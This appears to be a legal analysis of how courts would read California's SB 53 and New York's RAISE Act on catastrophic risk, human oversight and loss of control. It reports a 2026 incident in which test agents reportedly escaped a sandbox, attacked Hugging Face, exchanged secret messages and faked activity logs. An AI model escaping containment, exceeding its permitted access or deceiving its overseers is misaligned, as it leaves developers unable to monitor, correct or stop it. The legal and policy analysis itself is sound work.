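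The present laws require developers to assess the risk of a disaster, which they can do without causing one. Large developers must describe how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer can ask specialists to judge a model's advice about a pathogen without anyone making the pathogen, just as engineers can estimate whether a dam would survive a flood without causing a flood.

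This reply is persuasive for weapons and hacking, because a developer can find a dangerous ability in a single conversation or on a single test network. It is weaker for harms that arise when thousands of copies of a model interact, since a small test may not reveal them. But if no competent developer could have anticipated such a harm, it was not foreseeable and so was not a catastrophic risk under the Act. Eden has therefore found a limit on what these laws can prevent, but courts could still apply the definition.

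### How large a risk is "material"

The leading American case on whether an uncertain event is material concerns a merger. In 1976 Combustion Engineering began talks about acquiring Basic Incorporated. Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued, arguing that the denials had misled them into selling too cheaply.

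In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court approved weighing the probability of an event against its expected magnitude to decide whether it is material. A merger can be so important to a small company that talks about it are material even when they may well fail. The Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks are immaterial until the companies agree in principle on price and structure. It said a clear line is easier for managers to follow, but no single fact can always determine whether something is material.

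The same weighing would make a large difference under SB 53. Here are three invented risks from a model over one year.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a train | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| Release of a pathogen | 0.1% | 12,000 | 12 |
| Sabotage of a ferry | 0.0001% | 60 | 0.00006 |

A developer that considered only probability might dismiss the pathogen as a one-in-a-thousand chance. If a court also weighs magnitude, the pathogen is about as serious as the train attack, and both are very probably material. The ferry risk is immaterial either way. *Basic* does not require anyone to multiply probability by magnitude, and a court would probably treat that calculation as one piece of evidence.

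SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people applies to the size of the harm if it happens, which is 60 deaths for the train attack and 12,000 for the pathogen. Both exceed the threshold, even though each averages only 12 deaths when the years in which nothing goes wrong are included.

A developer could raise two good objections to using *Basic*. First, "material" in securities law describes a fact that a reasonable investor would think important, while in SB 53 it describes the risk itself, and no investor is involved. SB 53 does resemble securities law in relying on disclosure, however, and it prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. Second, the definition already accounts for magnitude by setting a minimum, so "material" should refer only to probability. But then a risk of 60 deaths and an equally probable risk of 12,000 deaths would be equally material,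 which is an implausible reading of a law about catastrophes.

A court would therefore probably hold that a risk is material if a careful person deciding on a model's safeguards would take it into account, given how likely the harm is and how large it would be. The court would probably refuse to set a minimum percentage, as the Supreme Court in *Basic* refused to make agreement in principle the threshold for materiality.

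The developer could also make the weak argument that the definition concerns a risk that its activities "will" contribute to harm, not that they "could". People speak of a risk that it will rain even when they expect a dry day. Its better argument is that the definition does not specify a period. A risk of 0.1 percent a year grows to about 1 percent over ten years, so two honest experts could report very different figures for the same model.

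### What counts as a material contribution

Joshua Banka died in April 2010 after taking several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Federal law imposed a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant sold. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it.

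In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that "results from" ordinarily requires but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. If a baseball team wins 1–0, its victory results from its only home run. If it wins 5–2, nobody would say that the victory resulted from one early home run, although the run helped. Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court added that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser test.

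California's legislators wrote "materially contribute", but elsewhere in the same Act they used "results in" for stolen model weights and "causing" for loss of control. *Burrage* therefore gives the state a strong argument that a material contribution can be less than a but-for cause.

The developer would turn to California's own negligence law, which calls an act a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a suit over a 12-year-old boy's drowning, the Supreme Court of California preferred a jury instruction with that test to an older one that used but-for cause.

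The substantial-factor and but-for tests usually lead to the same result. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, describes a substantial factor as more than "remote or trivial". An optional sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges omit that sentence when two causes operated independently and either was enough to cause the harm.

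Courts quoted in the notes to the instruction count even a very minor force if it does cause harm, but they exclude an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part in causing it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* requires less. Exposure need only have been a substantial factor contributing to the victim's risk of cancer, because doctors cannot trace a tumour to particular fibres.

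A court would probably borrow the low minimum from the substantial-factor test without requiring but-for cause in every case. SB 53's exception for public information supports this reading. If the Act already excluded harm that would have happened anyway, a developer would seldom need a separate exception for information that a criminal could easily have found elsewhere. The Act also requires a prediction about a group of possible events, and nobody can say whether an attack that has not happened would have succeeded without the model.

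A criminal's deliberate choice to misuse the model would not normally protect the developer either. The first RAISE Act excluded harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor, that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The present definition has no such rule, and the first kind of conduct it lists, helping to create or release a weapon, usually involves a person seeking the weapon.

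### One step in ten

The listed conduct is "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer might argue that the phrase covers only a model that can guide someone through the whole project as an expert would. The state would argue that expert-quality help with any part is enough. The state's reading is better, because "assistance" ordinarily includes partial help. The word "expert-level" must still limit the phrase, so it would exclude routine services such as translating a manual or explaining school chemistry.

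"Expert-level" describes the help, so advice can count whether it goes to a trained chemist or a beginner. A court would need specialists to compare the model's answers with a human expert's. An early draft of SB 1047 used a different comparison. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered a capability that could enable harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. SB 53 does not expressly require that comparison, but it would be useful evidence of a material contribution.

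Suppose that making a certain chemical weapon takes ten steps. A group of amateurs completes nine from textbooks but repeatedly fails at the remaining one. A frontier model identifies their mistake and tells them how to fix it, and they finish the weapon and kill 60 people.

The model supplied only one of the ten steps, but its contribution was not 10 percent, because the weapon required all ten. If the group could not have finished without the model's help, that help was both a but-for cause and a substantial factor. Under ordinary negligence rules, the amateurs' own work would not excuse the developer. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) tells jurors that a defendant cannot avoid responsibility merely because another person was also a substantial factor in causing the harm.

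The harder case is one in which the group might have succeeded anyway. Since SB 53 requires a forecast, the natural comparison is between the chance of success with the model and the chance without it:

share due to the model = (chance with it − chance without it) ÷ chance with it

If the model raises the group's chance from 2 percent to 10 percent, it accounts for 80 percent of the danger, and a court would almost certainly call that material. If the chance rises only from 9 percent to 10 percent, the model accounts for 10 percent of the danger, and the outcome would be uncertain. In *Burrage*, Scalia asked whether making a death 50, 15 or 5 percent more likely would be enough, and answered "Who knows." He thought such uncertainty unacceptable in a criminal trial. A California judge hearing a civil penalty case would probably tolerate more of it.

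The developer's best defence might be SB 53's exception for information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from "a source" that is not a foundation model. SB 1047's version covered information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain. SB 53 does not mention the ordinary person, so an article in a specialist journal that anyone can buy is probably public even if few people would find it. A rival company's model doesn't count as a source, even if it freely gives the same answer.

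The main dispute will be about "form". If the ten steps appear in forty separate papers, some of which contain errors, and a model combines them into one corrected set of instructions, the developer would argue that every fact was public. The state would reply that the instructions were not, and it would probably win, because otherwise "in a substantially similar form" would add almost nothing. The phrase "a source" also slightly supports the state, although California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural.

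In the amateurs' case, the exception would protect the developer if the model repeated a paragraph from a textbook. It would very probably not apply if the model diagnosed a failed attempt from their description, because no public source contained that diagnosis.

### Counting people and injuries

"More than 50" means at least 51, and deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries are enough. A staff analysis written for the California Legislature in September 2025 loosely described the threshold as more than 50 deaths, but the enacted text expressly includes injuries. A court would not add casualties and property damage together, so an event that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

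SB 1047 would have left much more to the judge. It did not define "mass casualties". "Casualties" usually includes the wounded, but the phrase alone does not make clear whether 15 casualties would be enough.

"Serious injury" is the only vague term in SB 53's casualty threshold. SB 1047's provision on criminal conduct used "great bodily injury", an established term in California criminal law. SB 53's drafters chose a different term, which suggests that they did not intend to import the criminal standard. The label "catastrophic" still favors limiting the term to graver injuries, but the instruction to construe the Act liberally favors a broader reading.

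A court would probably require a physical injury that needs substantial medical treatment. Under that reading, 51 wrist fractures that needed surgery would count and 51 sprains would not. Clean fractures that healed in a cast would remain in doubt.

### Property and a market crash

SB 53 counts intangible property, so it covers stolen cryptocurrency and valuable records destroyed in a cyberattack. Copied information is a harder case because the owner still has it. If a model steals a drug formula and publishes it, the company keeps the formula but loses the secrecy that made it valuable. A court would probably call that damage to intangible property, though the company would have to prove how much value it had lost.

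Lost business is less likely to count. The first RAISE Act covered "damages to rights in money or property", and "damages" ordinarily means money that compensates for a loss, which could include lost profits. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead cover "damage to, or loss of, property". A factory that closes for a week after a cyberattack loses expected sales, but it did not yet own the money from them.

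Suppose a frontier model working unsupervised at an investment firm publishes false reports that a large bank is insolvent. Shares lose $3 billion in value in an afternoon, without any physical damage. Under the first RAISE Act, the shareholders' losses might well have been damages to rights in property. The present New York law excludes them because the New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026), a section that takes effect on 1 January 2027, provides that a loss in the value of equity is not damage to or loss of property.

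California has the same rule in its Business and Professions Code and repeats it for the whistleblower rules in section 1107.2 of the Labor Code. Neither the Attorney General nor an employee can therefore rely on a fall in share prices to show a catastrophic risk.

The exclusion covers a fall in the value of shares, not the loss of the shares themselves. If the model broke into brokerage accounts and transferred shares worth $1.1 billion to a thief, a court would very probably count the loss, because the owners would have lost property. It would very probably also count the loss if the model tricked investors into paying $1.1 billion for worthless shares, because the definition expressly includes theft by false pretense.

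Bonds are a harder case, since a bond is debt, not equity. The state could argue that because the legislature excluded only equity, other falls in market value still count under the definition. The developer would answer that a fall in a bond's price does not damage the bond, and that the legislature mentioned equity only to remove doubt. A court is somewhat more likely to accept the developer's reading. Even if the developer lost that argument, the state would have to show that the model committed one of the listed acts. Spreading false rumours is not a cyberattack, and it is theft only if the model obtained somebody's property by doing it.

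Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not adjust its dollar threshold for inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys today, so the definition will gradually cover smaller losses in real terms.

### One flaw at a thousand firms

The phrase "a single incident" is the most likely to produce a surprising result. For example, a frontier model running without human supervision could find a flaw in widely used accounting software and use it to break into a thousand firms over six months, with each firm losing $1.2 million. The losses would total $1.2 billion, but no single firm's loss would come near the threshold.

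The developer would say that a thousand break-ins on different days are a thousand incidents. SB 1047 would be good evidence for this reading, because it covered a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure in 2024, and the legislature arguably knew the difference when it used "single incident" in 2025. The state would reply that the model carried out one continuous campaign through one flaw. It could add that the definition ties the incident to the model's "conduct", a word that can describe a long course of action. Insurers and policyholders have a similar dispute when a policy limits payment for each "occurrence", and courts often count occurrences by their cause.

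The state's reading is slightly more likely to win if the same running system attacked all the firms in a connected campaign. The drafters probably wanted to spare developers from adding up unrelated losses, and these losses are related. But a court could easily decide the other way, and a long pause or a change of method between attacks would help the developer.

If two hundred unconnected criminals had each used the model to exploit the same flaw, the developer would very probably win. The attacks would have the flaw in common, but each criminal would have decided separately to carry one out. The criminals would also have been directing the model, so the item on unsupervised conduct might not apply.

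The type of loss could matter as much as the number of incidents. If thieves took $500,000 from each firm and the other $700,000 was lost sales, the property loss would probably total only $500 million, half the threshold.

The developer still could not leave the flaw out of its risk assessment just because the attacks took six months. If the model could foreseeably have attacked all thousand firms in one weekend and taken more than $1 billion, the risk of a single incident that large existed from the start.

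### The most probable reading

Under these readings, a catastrophic risk is one that a competent frontier developer would anticipate and take seriously, given its probability and size. The risk must be that the developer's activities will contribute more than trivially to one connected event of a listed kind. That event must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or take more than $1 billion of property, not counting falls in share value.

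Courts are very likely to apply the numbers, the closed list and the exclusion of share values as written, because any other reading would contradict the text. They are almost as likely to use an objective test of foreseeability. They are fairly likely to hold that a material contribution need not be the main cause, and somewhat less likely to hold that it need not be a but-for cause. They are only moderately likely to weigh probability against magnitude, since *Basic* interpreted a different kind of law. "Single incident" is the least predictable part of the definition. In New York, the Department of Financial Services could reduce the uncertainty with a rule on when attacks count as one incident, and a court would probably uphold it.

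## Autonomy, human oversight and loss of control

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct, two of which depend on how much control people have over the model. Its definition of a critical safety incident raises the same issue in different words. The Act's text, as published on the legal research site CounselStack, contains four phrases that are easy to confuse.

| Phrase in SB 53 | Where it appears | What it helps decide |
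|---|---|---|
| "varies in its level of autonomy" | Definition of an AI model | Whether the Act covers the system at all |
| "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Definition of catastrophic risk | Whether a model's cyberattack or crime counts |
| "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Definition of catastrophic risk | Whether a model's escape counts, even without a crime |
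| "loss of control" | Definition of critical safety incident | Whether the developer must report a death or injury |

A model can fit one of these descriptions and not the others. A chatbot has some autonomy whenever it writes a sentence, but nobody has lost control of it. If a user tells an agent to steal from a bank's customers and then leaves for the weekend, the agent acts without supervision but hasn't evaded anyone.

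### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and ran them in a test environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

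California alleges that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a shared message board and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face over two and a half days (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. This time the cause was a test environment mistakenly left connected to the internet, while the instructions told the model, Claude, that it had no connection. The organisations' names resembled those of the invented targets. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that Claude "did not break out of a sandbox", according to CalMatters' transcript.

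### A definition that excludes almost nothing

SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. A developer could try to argue that the words about autonomy require a system to have substantial autonomy, or that they require the particular system's autonomy to vary, so a model with a fixed level falls outside the Act.

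The history of the phrase is a good answer to both. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and added that different AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy". The phrase described AI systems in general and set no minimum level of autonomy. California put it in a statutory definition in a 2024 law, AB 2885, and SB 53 uses the same wording. That wording was already in SB 53 when committee staff analysed the bill for the California Assembly in July 2025, when the casualty threshold was still 100 people.

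The EU AI Act similarly defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission concluded that this definition excludes systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement. Under the guidelines, a system qualifies even if a person types in every input, as long as it generates an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly.

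The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On this point the Court would very probably agree with the Commission, because the recital contains nearly the same statement. A California judge could treat the guidelines as evidence of how informed readers understand wording from the same source.

The canon against surplus words, under which courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, doesn't help the developer much. The autonomy phrase already has an effect, because it excludes machines such as a crane that moves only when its operator moves a lever. No frontier model is like that crane, since any model trained with more than 10^26 operations will produce outputs that nobody specified. The word "autonomy" will therefore almost never decide whether SB 53 applies.

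### Automatic rifles and automated cars

The definition of an AI model treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a little human effort reduces a system's autonomy without taking the system outside the definition. In *Cargill*, the seemingly similar word "automatically" did not cover a rifle whose shooter had to keep pushing it forward, but that reasoning can't help here.

A developer could apply *Cargill* to the oversight phrase instead, arguing that any continuing human effort means the model was not acting alone. But the machinegun law had no test for the quality of the shooter's effort, while SB 53 requires judges to decide whether oversight was "meaningful". That question is very similar to the one the justices declined to decide in *Duguid*, which was how much automation is too much.

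Cases about vehicles are more useful, though they mostly concern who is responsible for a machine rather than what "autonomous" means. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey driver accused of speeding blamed his cruise control. The appeals court held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it, and is no less responsible if the device fails. A Kansas court in *State v. Baker* (1977) also upheld a speeding conviction despite a faulty cruise control. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal court held that those in charge of a plane on autopilot still had to keep a constant lookout.

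These decisions support one step of the argument in an AI case, that people do not give up control of a machine merely by handing it a task. A developer that leaves a model running overnight has not lost control of it if somebody can see what it is doing and stop it.

California's Vehicle Code also shows how legislators set a minimum level of autonomy when they want one. It defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and it excludes ordinary driver assistance. SB 53's definition of an AI model sets no such minimum.

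The nearest thing to a ruling on how the public understands such words comes from an advertising case. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla had misled buyers with the name "Full Self-Driving Capability". The judge reasoned that buyers would probably expect the car to travel safely without a driver's constant attention. This is modest evidence that ordinary people think a machine that runs itself doesn't need watching.

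### When human oversight is "meaningful"

The oversight phrase applies to cyberattacks by a model, and to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Such conduct falls within the definition of catastrophic risk when oversight is poor, so the developer will usually be the one arguing that its oversight was good enough. If courts accepted a token overseer, a company could take its most dangerous tests outside this part of the definition by giving an employee an "approve" button.

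"Meaningful" has no settled technical meaning here. Diplomats and campaigners have debated "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. Data-protection law offers better evidence of what the word means. Under European regulators' guidelines on automated decisions, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. California's privacy regulator completed similar rules in September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53. Under those rules, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it and has authority to change the decision.

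Neither set of rules applies to SB 53, and both concern decisions about individuals, such as loans and jobs. But they fit the ordinary meaning of the phrase well. A court would probably ask whether a person knew enough about the model's conduct, early enough, and had enough power to change it.

If an employee must approve each action an agent takes but clicks "yes" every time without looking, a court would very probably find no meaningful oversight, because the employee has the power to intervene but doesn't know what the agent is doing. A court might well reach the same result if the employee tried to read everything and could not keep up. The state alleges that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in about 60 hours, or one every twelve seconds. Someone who read a sample of the actions and could halt the whole run would have a better claim to be supervising it.

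Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. Because SB 53 uses the word "human", such a monitor cannot be enough by itself. A developer would answer that people designed the monitor and use it to supervise the model. The Commission's guidelines give this argument some support, because they recognise that human involvement can be indirect and work through automated controls. The outcome should depend on what happens after an alert. Human oversight is meaningful if the monitor promptly warns an engineer who can stop the model, but there is no human oversight if the monitor only records a score that nobody reads.

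**A log reviewed a week later** is the developer's best case of the three, because "oversight" often means review after the event, as when a legislature holds hearings on what an agency has already done. But the statute describes "conduct with" no meaningful oversight, which suggests that oversight must accompany the conduct. A weekly review would have come too late to affect a two-and-a-half-day attack. It could be meaningful for a six-month fraud, since the reviewer could end it in the first week. A court would probably compare the delay with the speed of the conduct rather than set a fixed deadline.

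The attack on Hugging Face is a much easier case than any of these. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that no human had directed the intrusions, and OpenAI did not know about them while they were happening. OpenAI could cite its general monitoring of tests, but the statute concerns oversight of the conduct itself.

A court should not read "meaningful" human oversight in SB 53 as "reasonable" oversight. In an August letter to OpenAI, fifteen state attorneys general accused the company of running an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). "Reasonable" is a term from negligence law, and it invites debate about cost and industry practice. A company could have reasonable safeguards and still have nobody watching when its model attacks a hospital. Under SB 53, that attack would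 have had no meaningful human oversight, however careful the company had been.

### Does evasion need a purpose?

"Evade" usually suggests purpose. A man who happens to leave by the back door as the police arrive is not evading them. But biologists also say that a virus evades the immune system, without implying that the virus acts on purpose.

A developer would argue that SB 53 requires purpose and that software has none. John Lindsay of OpenAI made a related point at the hearing, saying that AI systems' growing ability to work with less human direction does not mean a model "has human intent". The developer's argument reads the statute too narrowly. If evasion required humanlike intent, no model could ever evade control, and this part of the definition would cover nothing.

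The state would answer that only the effect matters, so a model evades control whenever it ends up outside it. That reading is too broad, because the legislature used "loss of control" a few lines later, and different words in one statute presumably mean different things. If the off switch breaks and a model carries on with its work, its developer has lost control, but it would be odd to say the model evaded it.

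A court would probably settle on a middle reading, under which the model must do something that gets past a control. The judge could decide this from the model's behaviour, without a theory of machine minds. Useful evidence would include whether the model kept trying after a barrier stopped it, changed its methods or hid what it was doing.

On that reading, OpenAI's agents evaded control and Anthropic's probably did not. OpenAI's agents found a way out of an enclosure the company had built, whereas Anthropic's test was already connected to the internet. The state could reply that instructions are controls too. That is often right, since METR's testimony also mentioned companies that restrain models through prompts. But the instruction to Claude described the test falsely. The state's case would be much stronger if the instruction had prohibited Claude from using the internet.

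The words "developer or user" create two further problems. If a criminal tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, the model follows its user's instructions but evades its developer's control. The "or" means that evading either one's control is enough, but the state would have only a moderate chance of winning because the criminal did most of the evading. The second problem arises when a model refuses a user's request because its developer trained it to refuse. A court would almost certainly not call that evading the user's control, since that reading would be absurd.

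New York copied most of California's wording, but its language on control also requires that the loss of control materially increase catastrophic risk. This condition may be circular, because catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will evade control. A judge deciding whether a loss of control increased catastrophic risk may therefore have to ask again whether the model evaded control.

A court could avoid the circularity by focusing on the rest of the definition, which requires that the episode made an event with mass casualties or enormous property damage significantly more likely. An agent that escaped a test to look up a recipe would not meet that condition, but one that escaped and attacked a power company might. A New York judge would probably prefer this reading to declaring the provision meaningless, because it gives the added words some effect. The provision would then cover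 fewer escapes than California's phrase, which lacks those words.

### What it means to lose control

Experts have sometimes used "loss of control" for something far graver than the July attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which about a hundred experts wrote for a group of governments, used the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A developer would prefer this meaning because no company has yet suffered such an event.

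But SB 53's reporting provision makes the expert meaning, a permanent loss of human control over AI, unlikely. It requires a developer to report a loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury, normally within 15 days. Such a duty makes much more sense for events from which people recover. In ordinary speech, too, a loss of control can be temporary, as when a driver loses control on a wet road and regains it a few seconds later.

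The developer's better argument is that control means the power to stop the model. OpenAI always had that power. Lindsay told the hearing that the company stopped the tests and deactivated the experimental model once it discovered the attack. SB 53 supports this argument a little, because its definition of "affiliate" uses "control" in the corporate sense, in which a parent company controls a subsidiary even if it never gives an order.

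The argument would probably fail, because a power is of little practical value when nobody knows they need to use it. A driver who falls asleep has lost control of the car even though the brakes work. The context also differs, because one definition describes a relationship between companies and the other describes an event that causes injury. A court would probably hold that a developer loses control of a model when the developer can no longer direct or stop the model's conduct in practice, whether because it does not know what the model is doing or for some other reason.

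In their suit, the advocacy groups led by Irreplaceable Education Fund include a false report to the Philadelphia police among the autonomous acts they describe. If every unwanted act by a model were a loss of control, the phrase would cover ordinary mistakes. A court would probably still require that the model went beyond the bounds its developer or user had set, not merely that it did its task badly.

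### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

SB 53's 15-day reporting duty covers four kinds of critical safety incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, according to CounselStack. The 24-hour duty applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it does not widen the definition.

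As with the $40 million bank theft, the provision on stolen or altered weights applies only if somebody is hurt. Public accounts of the July attack describe no injury, so the provision would not have required a report even if the agents had copied their own weights to another company's servers.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises.** Hugging Face suffered harm from an unsupervised cyberattack, so the state could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised on a small scale. The argument is weaker than it would be for a nerve-gas attack that killed 12 people, where the danger of a larger disaster is obvious. The state would first have to prove that OpenAI's experimental models carried a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster large enough to meet the definition. It would then have to persuade the court that the much smaller cyberattack was that risk materialising, and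 it would probably fail.

OpenAI very probably lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, so SB 53's provision on loss of control that causes death or bodily injury did not apply. The legislature's choice to require death or injury is unusually clear. SB 1047 would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The legislature also removed financial losses from SB 53's provision before enacting it. If the agents had shut down a hospital's computers and one patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it.

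**Deception of the developer.** The last kind of incident requires no injury, and the July attack comes closest to it. It occurs when a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

There is good evidence of deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The messages alone might not be enough to show deception, because Lindsay described the channel as an improvised way to pass information between test runs, and a channel can be unexpected without being deceptive. Faking a log is much harder to explain innocently, since developers use logs to see what their models have done.

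The exception for evaluations is narrower than some reports suggest. KQED writes that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes deception only within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The company could argue that a hacking test naturally encourages a model to get around obstacles, including those set by the developer. But a court would probably hold that the exception did not apply. The exception makes sense because a developer that sets out to provoke deception learns little about danger when it succeeds, whereas the state would want to know about deception that surprises the developer during another test.

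The outcome would then depend on how the court read "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state would say that hundreds of agents had jointly attacked a company for days while nobody was watching, the kind of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk describes. OpenAI would say that the damage was far below a billion dollars, that the test ran without the safeguards on its public models, and that it had since shut down the experimental model. It would also ask what the risk had increased from, because the Act specifies no baseline. The natural baseline is what the developer reasonably believed before the episode. If that is the right baseline, the state would have roughly an even chance of winning.

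### Why the state said no

Snow told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, but did not say which requirement it failed to meet. He was partly repeating the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had said that a loss of control would have to be reasonably foreseeable to kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. That mistakenly applies the thresholds for catastrophic risk to the loss-of-control provision, which requires only one injury.

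A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident was not reportable. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings in late August, so the Office may have formed its view without the best evidence of deception.

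Another possible reason is that some of the models may not have been frontier models, which all four kinds of incident require. Guru said that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and SB 53 would not require a report about that model whatever it had done. Snow did not say whether OpenAI's experimental models were above the computing threshold.

Under *Yamaha*, a California court would give Snow's answer little weight, because it was brief and came without reasons. The answer would still help OpenAI if it were accused of failing to report, because the company could point out that the responsible office had publicly said no report was due. A judge would be reluctant to impose a large penalty on a company for agreeing with that office.

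Large frontier developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Such a summary could cover the danger that a model escapes during a test, but it will not include dangers the company has missed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the Act, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

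### *People v. OpenAI*

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance rules, but not SB 53. The unfair-competition claim could still rest on SB 53, though Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint does not mention the Act either.

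The older laws suit the facts better because the state can prove that a business practice is unfair or misleading without showing an injury or a risk of mass casualties. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, an end to the alleged nuisance and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to substantially comply with a subpoena of 30 September.

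If the state did add a claim under SB 53, it might not need to prove a critical safety incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not do the continuous monitoring its published safety policy called for. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, so a judge could find a violation on that basis without deciding what "loss of control" means.

The complaint uses "autonomous" for agents that act without a person directing each step, and it describes OpenAI's newest models as capable of more advanced actions "without human intervention". It does not treat autonomy as an excuse, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismissing talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The cruise-control cases take the same approach, holding the person who set the machine going responsible for what it does.

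The complaint uses "loss of control" more broadly. The Attorney General says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The word "irreversible" would be unnecessary if every loss of control were permanent, so even the employees' warning supports the broader, everyday meaning. The complaint also does not suggest that someone was hurt in each of the testing incidents. If injury is not part of the phrase's meaning, the words "causing death or bodily injury" in SB 53 are a separate condition, and the state would have to prove the death or injury as well as the loss of control.

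This evidence is limited because the complaint is an advocate's document, written more than a year after the legislature chose its words. The figure of 80 would matter more if OpenAI used the phrase "lost control" in its answer to the state, because a court could then reasonably ask why the company should be allowed to give the same words a much narrower meaning in a later case. If the phrase was the Attorney General's paraphrase, it would prove very little about how developers speak.

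### Likely readings

| Words | Likely reading | How firm | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "varies in its level of autonomy" | Covers every frontier model | Very firm | Almost nothing |
| "meaningful human oversight" | A person who knows of the conduct in time and can change it | Firm for blind approval and for AI monitors alone; moderate for later review | Proof that the industry had a settled standard by September 2025 |
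| "evading the control" | Conduct that gets past a control, with no need for human-like intent | Moderate | A ruling that effect alone is enough |
| "loss of control" | Inability to direct or stop a model in practice, even temporarily | Fairly firm | Strong evidence that legislators had the experts' meaning in mind |
| "causing death or bodily injury" | A separate condition that one injury satisfies | Very firm | An amendment |
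| Exception for evaluations | Covers only tests designed to provoke deception | Fairly firm | Reasoned guidance from the Office of Emergency Services |
| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | A significant rise over what the developer reasonably believed | Weak | A New York rule that sets a baseline |

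## Risk terms that companies write for themselves

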